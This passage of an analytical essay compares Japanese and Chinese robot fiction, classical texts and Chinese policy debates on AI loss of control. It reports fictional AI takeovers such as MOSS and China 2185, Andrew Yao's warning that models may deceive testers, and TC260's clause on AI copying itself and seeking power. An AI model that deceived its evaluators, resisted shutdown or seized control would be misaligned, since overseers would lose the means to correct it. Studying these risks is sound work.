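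Mori's best-known idea is also about fear. In a two-page essay in 1970, he proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots are almost human and liking drops into revulsion. He called this drop the uncanny valley. His example was a realistic artificial hand from Vienna, so cold and lifeless that shaking it was a shock. He advised engineers to stop short of full likeness and suggested a wooden hand modelled on that of a Buddhist statue. He evidently did not think a Buddhist upbringing would make people comfortable with every robot.

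Kaplan's *Who is Afraid of the Humanoid?* (2004) offers an explanation that depends less on spirits. He thinks people in the West understand themselves by comparison with machines, so a machine that does something only people could do before threatens their sense of being special. He writes that machines in Japan "do not seem to affect human specificity" (quoted in Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?*), and that the difference between natural and artificial matters less there. If he is right, Western fear should rise with each new humanlike ability while the Japanese stay calm, and Japanese authors should have little reason to treat being artificial as a misfortune.

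Tezuka's work fits that last expectation badly. Tenma casts Atom out because Atom is not a real boy. In *Metropolis*, two years before Atom appeared, a child goes to war after learning that it is artificial. Kaplan's article, which he calls a "preliminary exploration", compares aspects of Japanese culture with Western myths and novels. Comparing Japanese fiction with Western fiction would have been a more direct test.

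### The friendly robot as an industrial product

Other scholars argue that Japanese companies, officials and engineers have promoted the image of the friendly robot. Šabanović, who worked in a Japanese robotics laboratory and interviewed researchers in many others, argues that these researchers present robots as part of an old tradition that is partly a modern invention. Promoters often trace robots back to *karakuri*, mechanical dolls of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries. The dolls had fallen into relative obscurity by the 1960s, when people revived them to rebut the claim that Japan's technology came from abroad. Popular images of the 1930s, by contrast, often showed robots as threatening machines from other countries.

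The 2005 World Expo in Aichi promoted robots to more than 22 million visitors, who could see about a hundred kinds cleaning, giving directions and looking after children. The organisers placed *karakuri* dolls at the entrance to the robot pavilion. The economics ministry wanted "partner robots" to become a major industry. The makers of Paro, a robot seal for elderly people, present it as a family member by supplying each one with a birth certificate in the style of a Japanese family register.

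*Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010), published in The American Interest, describes Innovation 25, a plan that Shinzo Abe's government introduced in 2007. The plan set aside $26 billion over ten years for robot technology, which was supposed to lift the economy and preserve the traditional extended family. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson finds echoes of wartime propaganda in the plan. According to a review from The Japan Society, she sees it as using advanced technology to serve conservative family values. Borody notes that some nationalists also preferred robots to immigrants as a remedy for the shortage of workers. Humanoid robots had not become a normal part of Japanese homes by the plan's target year, 2025.

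More recent work reaches similar conclusions. *Staging the Robot*, which draws on 14 months of fieldwork in Japanese and British laboratories in 2022–2023, describes demonstrations that make care robots look more reliable than they are. It finds that the state, industry, media and universities often overlook the robots' intended users. Zhang (2023), in *How Does Culture Travel?*, includes consumers among those who built up the idea of a uniquely Japanese bond with robots. That seems right for Aibo, since owners rather than Sony treated the robot dogs as family.

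If promotion is the main cause, the friendly image of robots should grow stronger when companies have robots to sell, and people may privately be more worried than the advertising suggests. The contrast between the 1930s and the 2005 Expo supports this, as does comparative survey research, which Šabanović cites against the idea that the Japanese are uniquely accepting of robots. But promotion cannot explain where the image came from, because Atom appeared in 1951, well over a decade before Japanese factories began using industrial robots. Officials and companies adopted an already popular character, much as the Foreign Ministry did when it made Doraemon a cultural ambassador in 2008.

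Engineers borrowed from fiction in the same way. The team behind HRP-2, a humanoid robot that performed a Japanese folk dance, considered modelling it on Atom. They rejected the idea mainly because his slim, round body left too little room for the parts, but they also feared complaints about putting a child to work. They hired Yutaka Izubuchi, a designer for the animated series *Patlabor*, in which robots do construction and police work. The team wanted a robot for building sites and homes, but adopted the dance partly because they had found no commercial use for HRP-2 in six years of trying.

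Religion and promotion can both be part of the explanation. A Buddhist priest who prays for a robot can draw on centuries of practice, and a manufacturer can use that practice to sell robots. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho compared university staff in Japan and the United States and concluded that history, religion, economic structure and government policy explain robot adoption better than attitudes do.

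### *R.U.R.* in Tokyo and Tezuka's *Metropolis*

The story of robot rebellion reached Japan almost as soon as it reached the English-speaking world. The Tsukiji Little Theatre in Tokyo staged Čapek's *R.U.R.* in 1924 under the title *Jinzō ningen*, or "artificial human". Makoto Nishimura, a biologist, disliked the play's picture of artificial people as slaves who destroy their makers. In 1928, partly in reply, he exhibited Gakutensoku, one of Japan's first friendly robots. It was a large golden figure that used compressed air to move its head, smile and write with a pen. Nishimura wanted it to inspire people rather than work for them.

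Tezuka's *Metropolis* (1949) goes much further towards revolt. He was inspired by a single photograph of the female robot in Fritz Lang's film of the same name, which he had not seen. Duke Red, the leader of the criminal Red Party, orders a scientist to make a powerful artificial human. The scientist fears what the duke will do with it, so he pretends to have destroyed it and secretly raises the child, Michi, as his own. The Red Party kills the scientist. Michi goes to school, makes friends, saves a girl from an oncoming truck and searches for a father.

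Duke Red captures Michi and reveals that the child is an artificial being made on his orders for his own purposes. Michi turns on him and persuades the Red Party's slave robots to rebel. They burn the duke in his ship's boiler, and Michi declares war on the human race. The robots march along the sea floor to the city, where Michi knocks down skyscrapers. A school friend, Ken'ichi, tries to reason with Michi and then has to fight. The revolt fails because Michi's artificial cells depend on radiation from sunspots that the party created with a machine, and Ken'ichi's group has destroyed that machine. The citizens want Michi dead until a scientist explains what Duke Red did. Michi's classmates then watch their friend's body disintegrate.

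Tezuka's Metropolis is a full rebellion narrative, with enslaved robots, a leader and an attack on humanity. Tezuka based Atom, his friendly robot, on the rebellious Michi. The people in Metropolis do not show the "simple quiet acceptance" of robots that he attributed to the Japanese in 1982.

### Later stories of revolt and control

Kōbō Abe's novel *Inter Ice Age 4* (1958–59), which critics often call Japan's first full-length science fiction novel, has no robot workers. A scientist named Katsumi builds a computer that predicts the future. It forecasts that the seas will flood the land and that humans whom scientists have redesigned to live underwater will inherit the Earth. Katsumi cannot accept this future. The computer contains a simulation of his own mind that knows what he will do, and the simulation helps arrange his death. People in the novel lose control to a forecast they trust,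 which makes it a closer relative of Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" than of *R.U.R.*

The animated series *Casshern* (1973–74), which began eleven years before *The Terminator*, is a straightforward takeover story. A scientist builds an android to control pollution, but after lightning strikes the android, it raises a robot army and sets out to conquer humanity. The scientist's son gives up his human body and becomes an android to fight the army alongside a robot dog.

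*Doraemon: Nobita and the Steel Troops* (1986) brings a robot invasion into a children's series. Nobita finds the parts of a giant robot at the North Pole and puts it together as a toy. His friend Shizuka then accidentally destroys a skyscraper with it, but nobody dies because they are in an empty mirror world. The robot belongs to an army from Mechatopia, a planet whose robots once enslaved one another. After a revolution freed the robot slaves, the robots decided to capture humans as replacements.

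Lilulu, an android who looks like a girl, has come to prepare the attack. Shizuka finds her injured and looks after her, even though Lilulu has tried to kill her. When Lilulu tells her the history of Mechatopia, Shizuka remarks that it sounds like human history. Doraemon and the boys lure the army into the mirror world, where it finds nobody to capture. Lilulu, who has come to doubt the invasion, pleads with her commander to stop it, and he sentences her to death. Doraemon and Nobita free her, but the army discovers the trick and starts to win the battle at the exit. While the boys fight, Shizuka and Lilulu travel back in time to the old scientist who made Mechatopia's first two robots. He agrees to change them so that their descendants will care about others, but he is too weak to finish. Lilulu completes the work, knowing that it will erase her, and the army disappears with her.

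*Ghost in the Shell*, a manga by Masamune Shirow that Mamoru Oshii made into a film in 1995, is about a program that escapes its owners. Motoko Kusanagi, a police officer with a human brain and an artificial body, hunts the Puppet Master, a hacker who plants false memories in people's minds. The hacker turns out to be a program that a government agency created for espionage. It has become self-aware and asks for political asylum, while the agency tries to get it back or destroy it. In policy terms this is a loss of control, but the program doesn't want to rule anyone. It wants to be able to reproduce and die, as living things do, and it merges with Kusanagi to form a new being.

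In *AI Amok* (2020), whose Japanese title, *AI hōkai*, means "AI collapse", a medical system called Nozomi looks after the health of much of the population. It begins to sort people by their value to society and prepares to let the less valuable die. The police suspect its inventor, Kosuke Kiryu, and use another AI system to hunt him through cameras and phones. The police official leading the hunt has in fact tampered with Nozomi because he believes that Japan can no longer support its old and poor. Kiryu restores the system, which had never rebelled but had the power to kill because the country depended on it.

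### Good and evil among humans and robots

| Work | Who starts the harm | Machines that help people | How the conflict ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Metropolis* | Duke Red, then Michi and the slave robots | Michi, before the revolt | Michi dies and the classmates grieve |
| *Casshern* | An android built to control pollution | A robot dog and the android hero | The hero defeats the android's army |
| *Steel Troops* | The robots of Mechatopia | Doraemon and, later, Lilulu | Lilulu changes the first robots |
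| *Ghost in the Shell* | A government agency and its program | None that is wholly a machine | The program merges with Kusanagi |
| *AI Amok* | A police official | Nozomi, before and after the tampering | The inventor restores the system |

Japanese fiction thus includes conquest, slavery and attempted extermination by machines, so its robots are not simply friends. But in most of these works, both humans and robots can be good or evil. Michi has a criminal maker but also loyal human friends, and Lilulu belongs to the invading army but saves the people it came to enslave. *Jetter Mars*, a 1977 series that Tezuka devised, is built around the same idea. Its robot boy has to learn right from wrong while one guardian wants to use him for war and another wants to raise him like a human child.

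This pattern isn't exclusively Japanese. The managers in Čapek's *R.U.R.* share the blame for the robots' revolt, and *Terminator 2* has a robot on each side. A handful of famous titles also can't show how common the pattern is in Japan, where publishers have issued thousands of robot stories. These examples do show that Japanese audiences had their own stories of robot conquest, some by the same artists who created Atom and Doraemon.

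These works differ most from recent technical scenarios in what makes the machines dangerous. How people treat a machine affects what it does, as when Michi rebels after being betrayed and Lilulu changes sides after being treated kindly. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* has no grievance, and its goals came from its training, so kindness would not have changed it. The closest Japanese parallel to Agent-4 is the android in *Casshern*, which nobody has wronged. In *Steel Troops*, Shizuka's friendship wins over only Lilulu, but stopping the rest of the army requires changing how its makers designed the first robots.

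## China: intelligent machines in classical texts and science fiction

Chinese literature only partly supports the idea that a belief in spirits makes people comfortable with thinking machines. It has some friendly robots, but two of the best-known classical passages about machines are less welcoming. In one, a king nearly executes an engineer, and in the other, a gardener is ashamed to use a water lift. MOSS, the most famous AI in Chinese film, concludes that destroying humanity is the best way to preserve human civilisation.

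### Yan Shi's automaton

The *Liezi* is a Daoist book traditionally attributed to Lie Yukou, a philosopher of the fifth century BCE. It probably took its present form in the fourth century CE, or in the third according to The World of Chinese (2025). One of its stories is about King Mu of Zhou, who ruled in the tenth century BCE. In Lionel Giles's translation (Lie, 1912, *Liezi, Book 5*), the king is returning from a tour of the west when he meets a craftsman named Yan Shi. The next day Yan Shi comes to court with a companion. The king asks who the man is, and Yan Shi replies that he made him.

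The figure walks briskly and moves its head. It sings in tune when Yan Shi touches its chin and dances in time when he touches its hand. The king, watching with the women of his harem, can hardly believe that it isn't alive. Near the end of the performance, the automaton winks at the women and makes advances to them. The king is enraged and about to have Yan Shi killed, so the terrified craftsman takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint.

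The king then examines the parts and finds a complete set of artificial organs. When he removes the heart, the mouth can no longer speak. Without the liver the eyes cannot see, and without the kidneys the legs cannot walk. Delighted, he wonders aloud whether human skill can equal the Creator's, and he takes the craftsman and the automaton home.

King Mu fears a sexual rival, and his fear ends as soon as he learns that the rival is a machine. In *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, the trouble comes from making an artificial being at all. Old Rossum's wish to do God's work is a sign of madness, whereas the king finds the same achievement wonderful. He also blames the maker for what the automaton did. The king never asks why the automaton winked, and the story doesn't explain whether the wink was Yan Shi's joke, a fault in the mechanism or the automaton's own idea.

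Writers of the Tang dynasty (618–907) kept the story's jealousy and deception. *Tang Dynasty Rhapsodies on Puppetry* (Milburn, 2025) discusses a retelling by Lin Zi and a companion piece by Xie Guan about a siege in 200 BCE. The Xiongnu, a people from the northern steppe, had trapped the first Han emperor near the city of Pingcheng. According to the early histories, the wife of the Xiongnu ruler arranged a peace. In Xie's version, she does so because a carver has made a moving wooden woman so beautiful that the wife fears her husband will marry it. The puppet serves as a weapon that works by fooling people, and it has no aims of its own.

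Something closer to a fear of losing control appears in writings from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE). Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations* recounts how descriptions of imaginary self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds led to worries about destruction that people could not contain. In wartime, such devices could be frightening even if they had no minds.

### The gardener and the well-sweep

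The other classical passage comes from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist book named after a philosopher of the fourth century BCE. In James Legge's translation (Chinese Text Project), Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, sees an old man watering his vegetables by climbing in and out of a well with a jar in his arms. Zigong recommends a well-sweep, a weighted wooden lever that could water a hundred plots in a day.

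The gardener looks angry and then laughs. He knows about the device but would be ashamed to use it. His teacher taught him that ingenious devices lead to crafty behavior, which leads to "a scheming mind". A person with such a mind loses their simplicity, their spirit becomes restless, and the Dao, the Way that governs nature and that people should follow, cannot stay with them. The thesis *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* translates the Chinese phrase for "scheming mind" more literally as "machine heart".

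In this argument the harm comes from a tool that works perfectly. A safer well-sweep would not answer the gardener's objection, because he is worried about the habit of treating everything as a problem of effort and yield. Applied to AI, his objection would count against even an obedient and harmless assistant. It is not a prediction of takeover, but people who judged every decision by its efficiency would have little reason to keep making decisions that a machine could make faster.

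The *Zhuangzi* includes the gardener's rejection of machines but also criticises him. Zigong had learned from Confucius that a wise man gets large results from little effort, and the meeting shakes him so much that he walks thirty *li*, roughly twelve kilometres, before he recovers. When he describes the meeting, Confucius replies that the gardener only pretends to practise the arts of the earliest age, and that he looks after what is inside him but neglects what is outside.

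### The Daoist case for coexistence

In August 2020, the Berggruen Institute's China Center at Peking University and the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge held an online workshop on AI and the Chinese classics as part of Global AI Narratives. At the workshop, Gai Fei, a lecturer in Chinese philosophy at Yunnan University, argued that Daoist ideas make a superhuman machine less of a threat.

The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* summarises her argument, which starts from how different traditions see supernatural beings. In Greek myth and the monotheistic religions, gods stand above humans, and ghosts and demons are often evil and refuse to communicate. In Chinese mythology, supernatural beings deal with people regularly, often mean them no harm, and may bless those who treat them well. Daoists also believe that people are masters of their own way and can become deities. Someone with these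 beliefs thinks they already live among beings more powerful than humans and could become one, so they are less likely to see a superhuman AI as a competitor for the top place. They may expect to live with it and even to become superhuman by working with it.

Gai distinguishes two uses of technology. One is practising a skill, as when people use AI to produce more and live better. The other is practising the Way, which would mean reaching harmony with AI. In this comparison's terms, the first treats AI as a servant and the second comes close to treating it as a collective partner, since the spirits in her argument bless people who fulfil their duties towards them.

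Another speaker at the workshop, Zhang Baichun, a historian of technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found that Mohist, Daoist and Confucian scholars were all apprehensive about new devices, which they expected to disrupt the existing order. They regarded automatic machines and weapons as supernatural and distrusted them for that reason. This is awkward for Gai's argument, which depends on people finding the supernatural reassuring. She could answer that a self-firing weapon, unlike a good spirit, does not talk to people or return their kindness. But then the reassurance would depend on how a particular machine behaves, and a Daoist would have as much reason as anyone else to fear one that behaved badly.

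Chinese mythology also has powerful beings who refuse their place. In the sixteenth-century novel *Journey to the West*, the monkey Sun Wukong, born from a stone, studies the secrets of immortality and receives a minor post in heaven. Insulted, he declares himself the equal of heaven and defeats its armies. The Buddha traps him under a mountain for five hundred years, and a monk later controls him with a headband that tightens painfully on command. He becomes a Buddha at the end of the novel. Because the boundary in Gai's argument is open, Sun Wukong can rise, but he also has a higher status to fight for.

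Zhang used his research to defend the philosophers against the charge that they had held back Chinese technology. Inventors were active in the Warring States period and under the Han, Tang, Northern Song and Yuan dynasties, whatever the philosophers thought. This finding also limits Gai's argument, because if the classics had so little effect on what engineers built, they may have little effect on what people now think of AI.

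The Berggruen Institute observes that Chinese attitudes often seem to mirror the Western idea of machines as slaves with human masters, and attributes this to 150 years of imported thought, including Hollywood films. Yet it concludes that Chinese tradition departs from this model. Both statements can be true if the tradition contains an alternative that few people now use. Gai's account would then describe that alternative, and only opinion research could show how many people hold it. The institute notes that her idea of becoming superhuman through technology also has a Western counterpart. Elon Musk has proposed linking brains to computers, but because this might prevent AI from dominating people.

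*Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* makes the narrower claim that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed by AI than their Western counterparts. Its author, Bing Song, directs the China Center and wrote one of the four chapters on China in *Imagining AI*. A Big Think article objects that the early followers of these schools often condemned machines. This doesn't refute her claim, since philosophers today can adopt a school's view of spirits without adopting its view of machines, but it shows that the same classics could also support alarm about AI.

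In *The New Classic of Mountains and Seas*, Qiu Anxiong, an artist who took part in the workshop, paints modern machines into classical-style landscapes, with tanks shaped like ducks and missiles shaped like fish. His animations show a future in which people stay indoors and live entirely through virtual reality.

### Servants, and doubts about obedience

The earliest AIs in modern Chinese science fiction were servants. According to the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, Wu Yan of the Southern University of Science and Technology finds that stories written before the economic reforms of the late 1970s hardly distinguish between computers, robots and AI. The machines are all obedient, and many are educational. Wu also wrote the chapter in *Imagining AI* that covers the period from antiquity to the era of Deng Xiaoping.

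Between 1978 and 1983, writers began to ask how such machines would learn and what moral rules they should follow. In Wei Yahua's "Conjugal Happiness in the Arms of Morpheus" (1981), a scientist marries a robot who does whatever he says. Her obedience makes him a petty tyrant, and she burns his research when he drunkenly orders her to. This resembles the harm that the gardener in the *Zhuangzi* feared, because the machine works as designed but makes its owner worse. According to Wu, later writers turned to rebellious AI and to machines that deliberately disguise what they are doing, as Agent-4 does to avoid detection in *AI 2027*.

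### *China 2185*

Liu Cixin, later famous for *The Three-Body Problem*, began his first novel, *China 2185*, in 1985 and says he finished it in 1989, two months before the army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. No publisher ever printed it. In the opening chapter, available in English in Liu (2019), *A translation of the prologue from „China 2185“ by Liu Cixin*, a young engineer enters Mao Zedong's mausoleum at night and scans Mao's brain. His institute can simulate an object molecule by molecule. It has already simulated a bottle of milk, and the simulated milk went sour after three days. The engineer has scanned five other dead people's brains and wants to find out what a simulated brain will do.

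All six minds come back to life in a computer. According to *Translator's Foreword*, the public votes to connect the computer to the national network, and one of the six escapes, an ordinary old man, not Mao. He copies himself millions of times and founds a digital state, the Republic of Huaxia, which takes over the networks and brings China close to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The republic lasts 850 years by its own reckoning, but only two hours pass outside. China's leader, a 29-year-old woman, ends it by shutting down the whole internet. She later decides to build a new network that will not be open to everyone.

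In these events, humans lose control of software that began as people, and it attempts a takeover. The danger comes from copying and speed, advantages that Agent-4 also has in *AI 2027*. Liu's humans are luckier because they can still switch everything off and a leader is willing to accept the consequences.

Critics mostly read the novel as political. De Gruyter's *Understanding the Dynamics of China Through Science Fiction* describes the digital uprising as a cry for democracy, while the encyclopedia entry *China 2185* calls the new republic totalitarian. The article *八十年代的現代性想像* ("Imagining Modernity in the 1980s") treats the war as a conflict between two human ideologies, modern nationalism and an older loyalty to Chinese culture. The plot supports this last reading, since the digital citizens spend their final moments preparing a model of Chinese culture that they hope will last for ever,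 and they show no interest in ruling on behalf of machines.

### Machines that learn and jobs that are not real

Recent writers know more about how AI works. Sanfeng, the pen name of Feng Zhang, who wrote the *Imagining AI* chapter on recent fiction, contrasts giving a machine explicit rules of logic with building networks, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn from data. Chinese authors noticed the shift to learning, he says, and writers such as Xia Jia, Hao Jingfang and Chen Qiufan now look for the origins of a robot's consciousness in what it has learned.

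In Hao's story "Qiankun and Alex", Qiankun is the most capable AI system on Earth and manages services all over the world. Its programmers instruct it to learn from a three-year-old boy who cannot yet explain his own wishes. Of the works discussed here, this story gives the clearest picture of partnership between a person and a more powerful machine.

Chen's "The Job Savior" is less comforting. It appeared in *AI 2041* (2021), a collection he wrote with Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google in China. The story takes place in San Francisco, where AI has displaced so many workers that companies specialise in finding them new jobs. A firm called OmegaAlliance promises everyone a job, but a rival's employees discover that the jobs are simulations that produce nothing anybody uses.

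These workers have become obsolete, and a company hides this from them by faking the work. Nobody has attacked them, and the system gives them what they asked for. Blood Knife's *The Digital Age of Enlightenment* describes the collection as optimistic overall, with AI becoming a weapon against ordinary people only if it goes unchecked. "The Job Savior" fits that description because the deception is a business decision and a competitor exposes it.

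### MOSS and the *Wandering Earth* films

In the films *The Wandering Earth* (2019) and *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023), directed by Frant Gwo, the Sun is about to destroy the Earth. Humanity builds thousands of giant engines to push the planet to another star, a journey of 2,500 years, or a hundred generations. In the second film, a prequel, the plan is called the Moving Mountain Project after a fable about an old man who sets out to dig away two mountains and trusts his descendants to finish. The fable comes from the *Liezi*, which also contains the story of Yan Shi's automaton, and Mao used it in a 1945 speech. The United Earth Government bans a competing plan, the Digital Life Project, which would preserve people's minds in computers.

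A Chinese team builds a quantum computer, 550W, to help manage the crisis. In one scene it interviews Liu Peiqiang, an astronaut who wants a post on a space station so that his wife and son can have places in the underground cities. He must answer without metaphors or rhetorical questions. Zhu quotes the exchange in a 2025 article on the film. The computer points out that Liu has forgotten his father-in-law, and that his wife has cancer and will die in 84.3 days. It says his "best option" is to give her place to the older man, who can look after the boy. Liu loses his temper and fails the test. Then his wife, who doesn't know what the computer advised, proposes the same arrangement.

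Later the government needs to detonate nuclear weapons on the Moon by hand, and 300 astronauts carry out the suicide mission after a call for those over fifty to step forward. Zhu concludes that human and machine reasoning converge in the film because both seek to save as many lives as possible, and that people make the result bearable by calling it love or duty.

For most of the film, 550W is a partner. At the climax, the engineer Tu Hengyu drowns in Beijing while trying to restart an internet server that will synchronise the Earth's engines. Before he dies, he connects digital copies of himself and his dead daughter to 550W. The copies restart the server with the computer's help, and the planet survives because of a technology that its government had banned.

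A scene during the credits changes the meaning of all this. In it, the computer, now calling itself MOSS, tells Tu's digital copy that it had a part in all the major crises, including some that have yet to happen, according to the plot summary *The Wandering Earth 2*. MOSS says that people are too attached to the past, present and future. In the translation in Peliplat's *Rating C+|The Wandering Earth II*, it adds, "The best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you."

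If MOSS is telling the truth, a hidden takeover had already begun while the heroes thought they were making their own choices. In the first film, which takes place later, MOSS calculates that the Earth is lost and decides to save the space station, which stores human embryos and knowledge. Liu Peiqiang sets fire to the computer with smuggled vodka, flies the station into Jupiter's burning atmosphere and saves the planet. His victory suggests that MOSS does not control everything, unless the crisis was another of its tests.

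MOSS is assigned to ensure the survival of civilisation and treats living people as one means of doing so. Like the robots in "With Folded Hands", it is misaligned without having any grievance against humans. The novelist Fei Dao, speaking at the November seminar, compared AI to a child that learns its values from the data people give it, and asked what a system would learn from the relationship between humans and MOSS in the first film. The prequel makes his question harder to answer, because the government in it also sacrifices people according to a calculation.

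Critics disagree about whether the film approves. An article in Bright Lights Film Journal describes MOSS as a benefactor that takes over work people would otherwise have had to organise together, and compares humanity's trust in it to trust in a god. The political theorist Jenco (2024) thinks the audience is meant to accept an obviously correct master plan under virtuous leaders. She adds that most Hollywood blockbusters don't offer more political argument either.

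### Answers to American models

*The Wandering Earth* earned more than half a billion dollars in China, according to The Conversation, which says its plot will seem familiar to Hollywood fans. Like HAL in *2001*, the film's computer, MOSS, watches people through a red camera lens and puts its mission above the crew. Liu Cixin's original novella has no such computer, and by adding one the film-makers made the Chinese story more like an American one.

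They also changed what they borrowed. Zhu compares Liu Peiqiang's interview to the test in *Blade Runner*, in which a policeman detects artificial people by their weak emotional responses. In the Chinese film, a machine tests the human, who fails because his emotions are too strong. Liu Peiqiang proves the computer wrong in the first film, as the hero of an American film usually would, but in the second his wife proves it right. Asia Times connects the film with China's embrace of collectivism and of judging actions by their results, though one blockbuster is weak evidence of a country's values.

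Chinese authors are cautious about claiming a national style. At the November seminar, Chen Qiufan said that his generation started by imitating Western science fiction and that most Chinese stories still belong to that tradition. Sanfeng pointed to the enormous influence of *Black Mirror*, a British television series about technology going wrong in everyday life. Xia Jia denied that there is any essential Chineseness and traced the differences to China's particular experience of modernisation. Baoshu, another novelist, thought that Chineseness appears in themes such as family lineage and duty to parents, but should not restrict what authors write. Feng argues more boldly in *Beyond poetic nostalgia* that writers including Liu, Chen and Mu Ming draw on China's own history to rework the relation between technology and ethics, instead of translating Western ideas.

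Plots in Chinese science fiction about AI vary widely. Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* describes *Artificial Gods*, an anthology of 14 stories by 12 Chinese authors, in which AI appears both as a "powerful destroyer" and as an innocent creature.

"The Rooster Prince" by Shuang Chimu, which Sanfeng's chapter discusses, is the most direct reply to an American model, Asimov's three laws of robotics. The story's own three laws require robots to observe propriety, as Ho and Hoang note in their review of *Imagining AI*. In the *Analects*, Confucius similarly tells a disciple not to look at, listen to, say or do anything improper. Asimov's robots have to work out what would harm a person and what a person has ordered, whereas a robot that follows propriety has to know its place among others and what that place requires. This makes it a member of a social order and more than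 a tool. Whether it would also be a partner depends on what humans owe it in return, because propriety can require obedience as easily as mutual respect.

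## China: what scientists and officials say about loss of control

Some of China's leading scientists fear the kind of takeover that MOSS describes in *The Wandering Earth 2*. They have said so at the United Nations, in the Communist Party's main newspaper and at a government-backed conference in Shanghai. Since 2024 a state standards committee has listed AI takeover among the technology's risks. Other Chinese scholars ask whose interests such warnings serve.

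Chinese academics have influence because they often bring policy ideas to the leadership. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) profiles four people who have done this for AI: the computer scientists Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

### Yi Zeng on extinction and coexistence

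Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. On 18 July 2023 he briefed the UN Security Council, and the state-run Global Times printed his text the next day under the title *AI for the good of international peace and security* (Zeng, 2023).

He argued that the AI systems of the time were not truly intelligent because they processed information without understanding it. He called it misleading for a chatbot to write "I think" when the model contains no "I". He concluded that people should never let AI decide to kill someone, conduct negotiations between countries or make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

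Zeng nevertheless told the Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. In the short term, he said, people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, and this AI does not understand what life and death are. AI could pose this danger without having a will of its own. In the long term, he said, people have not given a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, any practical reason to protect them, and he thought finding one might take decades.

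Zeng told the Council that his group's preliminary research suggested that finding one might require people to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He gave no details, but he seems to mean that a superintelligence could learn from human conduct how the strong should treat the weak.

In February 2026 Zeng returned to the subject in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator at the People's Daily, the party's newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains excerpts in English. Zeng describes superintelligence as a lifelike entity that would develop its own consciousness and have thoughts that people often could not follow. Zeng says people hope it will be "super-altruistic", but it might be "super-malevolent". Even a small difference between its goals and human values could end in catastrophe, he says, because its abilities would magnify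 the error.

Developers currently teach AI systems values mainly by having people rate their answers and training the systems to produce answers that people prefer. Zeng expects this method to fail with superintelligence. He would rather have AI develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, so that it behaves well without external rules. He also wants countries to avoid an arms race and slow down until they have a solid basis for safety.

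In the speech and the interview, Zeng describes a society in which humans and AI live side by side. Humans would treat weaker beings better, and AI would care about humans because it had become moral. In this comparison's terms, such an AI would be a collective partner. Gai Fei, the philosopher who spoke at the Berggruen workshop, also hoped for harmony with superhuman machines, but she thought Daoist ideas made those machines less of a threat. Zeng shares her hope but still warns of extinction. He thinks people must achieve coexistence to survive, and he doesn't claim to know how.

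Zeng's proposal also raises a problem that he does not resolve in the interview. An AI with its own moral judgement might disagree with people and act on its own view. If it were also far more capable than people, they could not overrule it and would depend on its kindness, like the citizens of Banks's Culture novels. A government that wants AI always to remain under human control could hardly accept this, even if the AI were as altruistic as Zeng hopes.

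### Andrew Yao on deception

Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves. If people did nothing, he said, "we are going to be eliminated". He thought this could happen because of the machines' own nature or because malicious people used them.

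In June 2025 Yao said that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this from the South China Morning Post. Deception could lead to loss of control because people judge an AI system largely by what it does when they test it. A system that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over would pass, much as Agent-4 does for a time in *AI 2027*. There was already some evidence of AI deception when Yao spoke. Singer and colleagues cite reports from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI of AI systems that deceived people to reach a goal or pretended to share human values.

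A month later Yao gave a more technical reason for concern. Yicai's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports his view that AI safety lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Computer scientists can often prove that a sorting program will always put a list in the right order, but nobody can yet prove that a large AI system will always be honest. Yao's warning doesn't assume that the machine is conscious or resents its makers.

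In October 2025, Yao signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of superintelligence, as did Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Digitimes quotes a researcher named Chen at DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, who thinks a slowdown is unlikely because "everyone is trying to profit from it". Chen also expects AI to bring serious social risks and wants technology companies to protect the social order.

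### Loss of control in the official framework

The most detailed official text is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the regulator that oversees China's internet and AI. The framework lists 26 risks, from biased training data to foreign restrictions on the supply of chips. The last, in a group called "ethical risks", is that AI will become uncontrollable. AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and seek power, "attempting to seize control from humans".

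This describes an attempted takeover, but in a single sentence at the end of the list. Earlier, the framework uses "loss of control" in a much more ordinary sense, to refer to systems in finance, energy or transport that fail because of misuse or an outside attack.

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. They moved the takeover risk to a new group of risks to society that follow from the use of AI, which also includes falling demand for labour and emotional dependence on chatbots. The clause now begins with a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that it ends with AI "vying with humanity for control".

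The treatment of loss of control elsewhere in the document is more significant than the new wording. Version 2.0 adds a principle on preventing uncontrolled risks that could threaten humanity's survival. A new appendix on trustworthy AI also puts human control first, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The appendix says people should keep the final decision at critical stages. The drafters also recommend circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch would stop a faulty system on an electricity grid, but it might not stop the AI described in the takeover clause, which could already have copied itself elsewhere.

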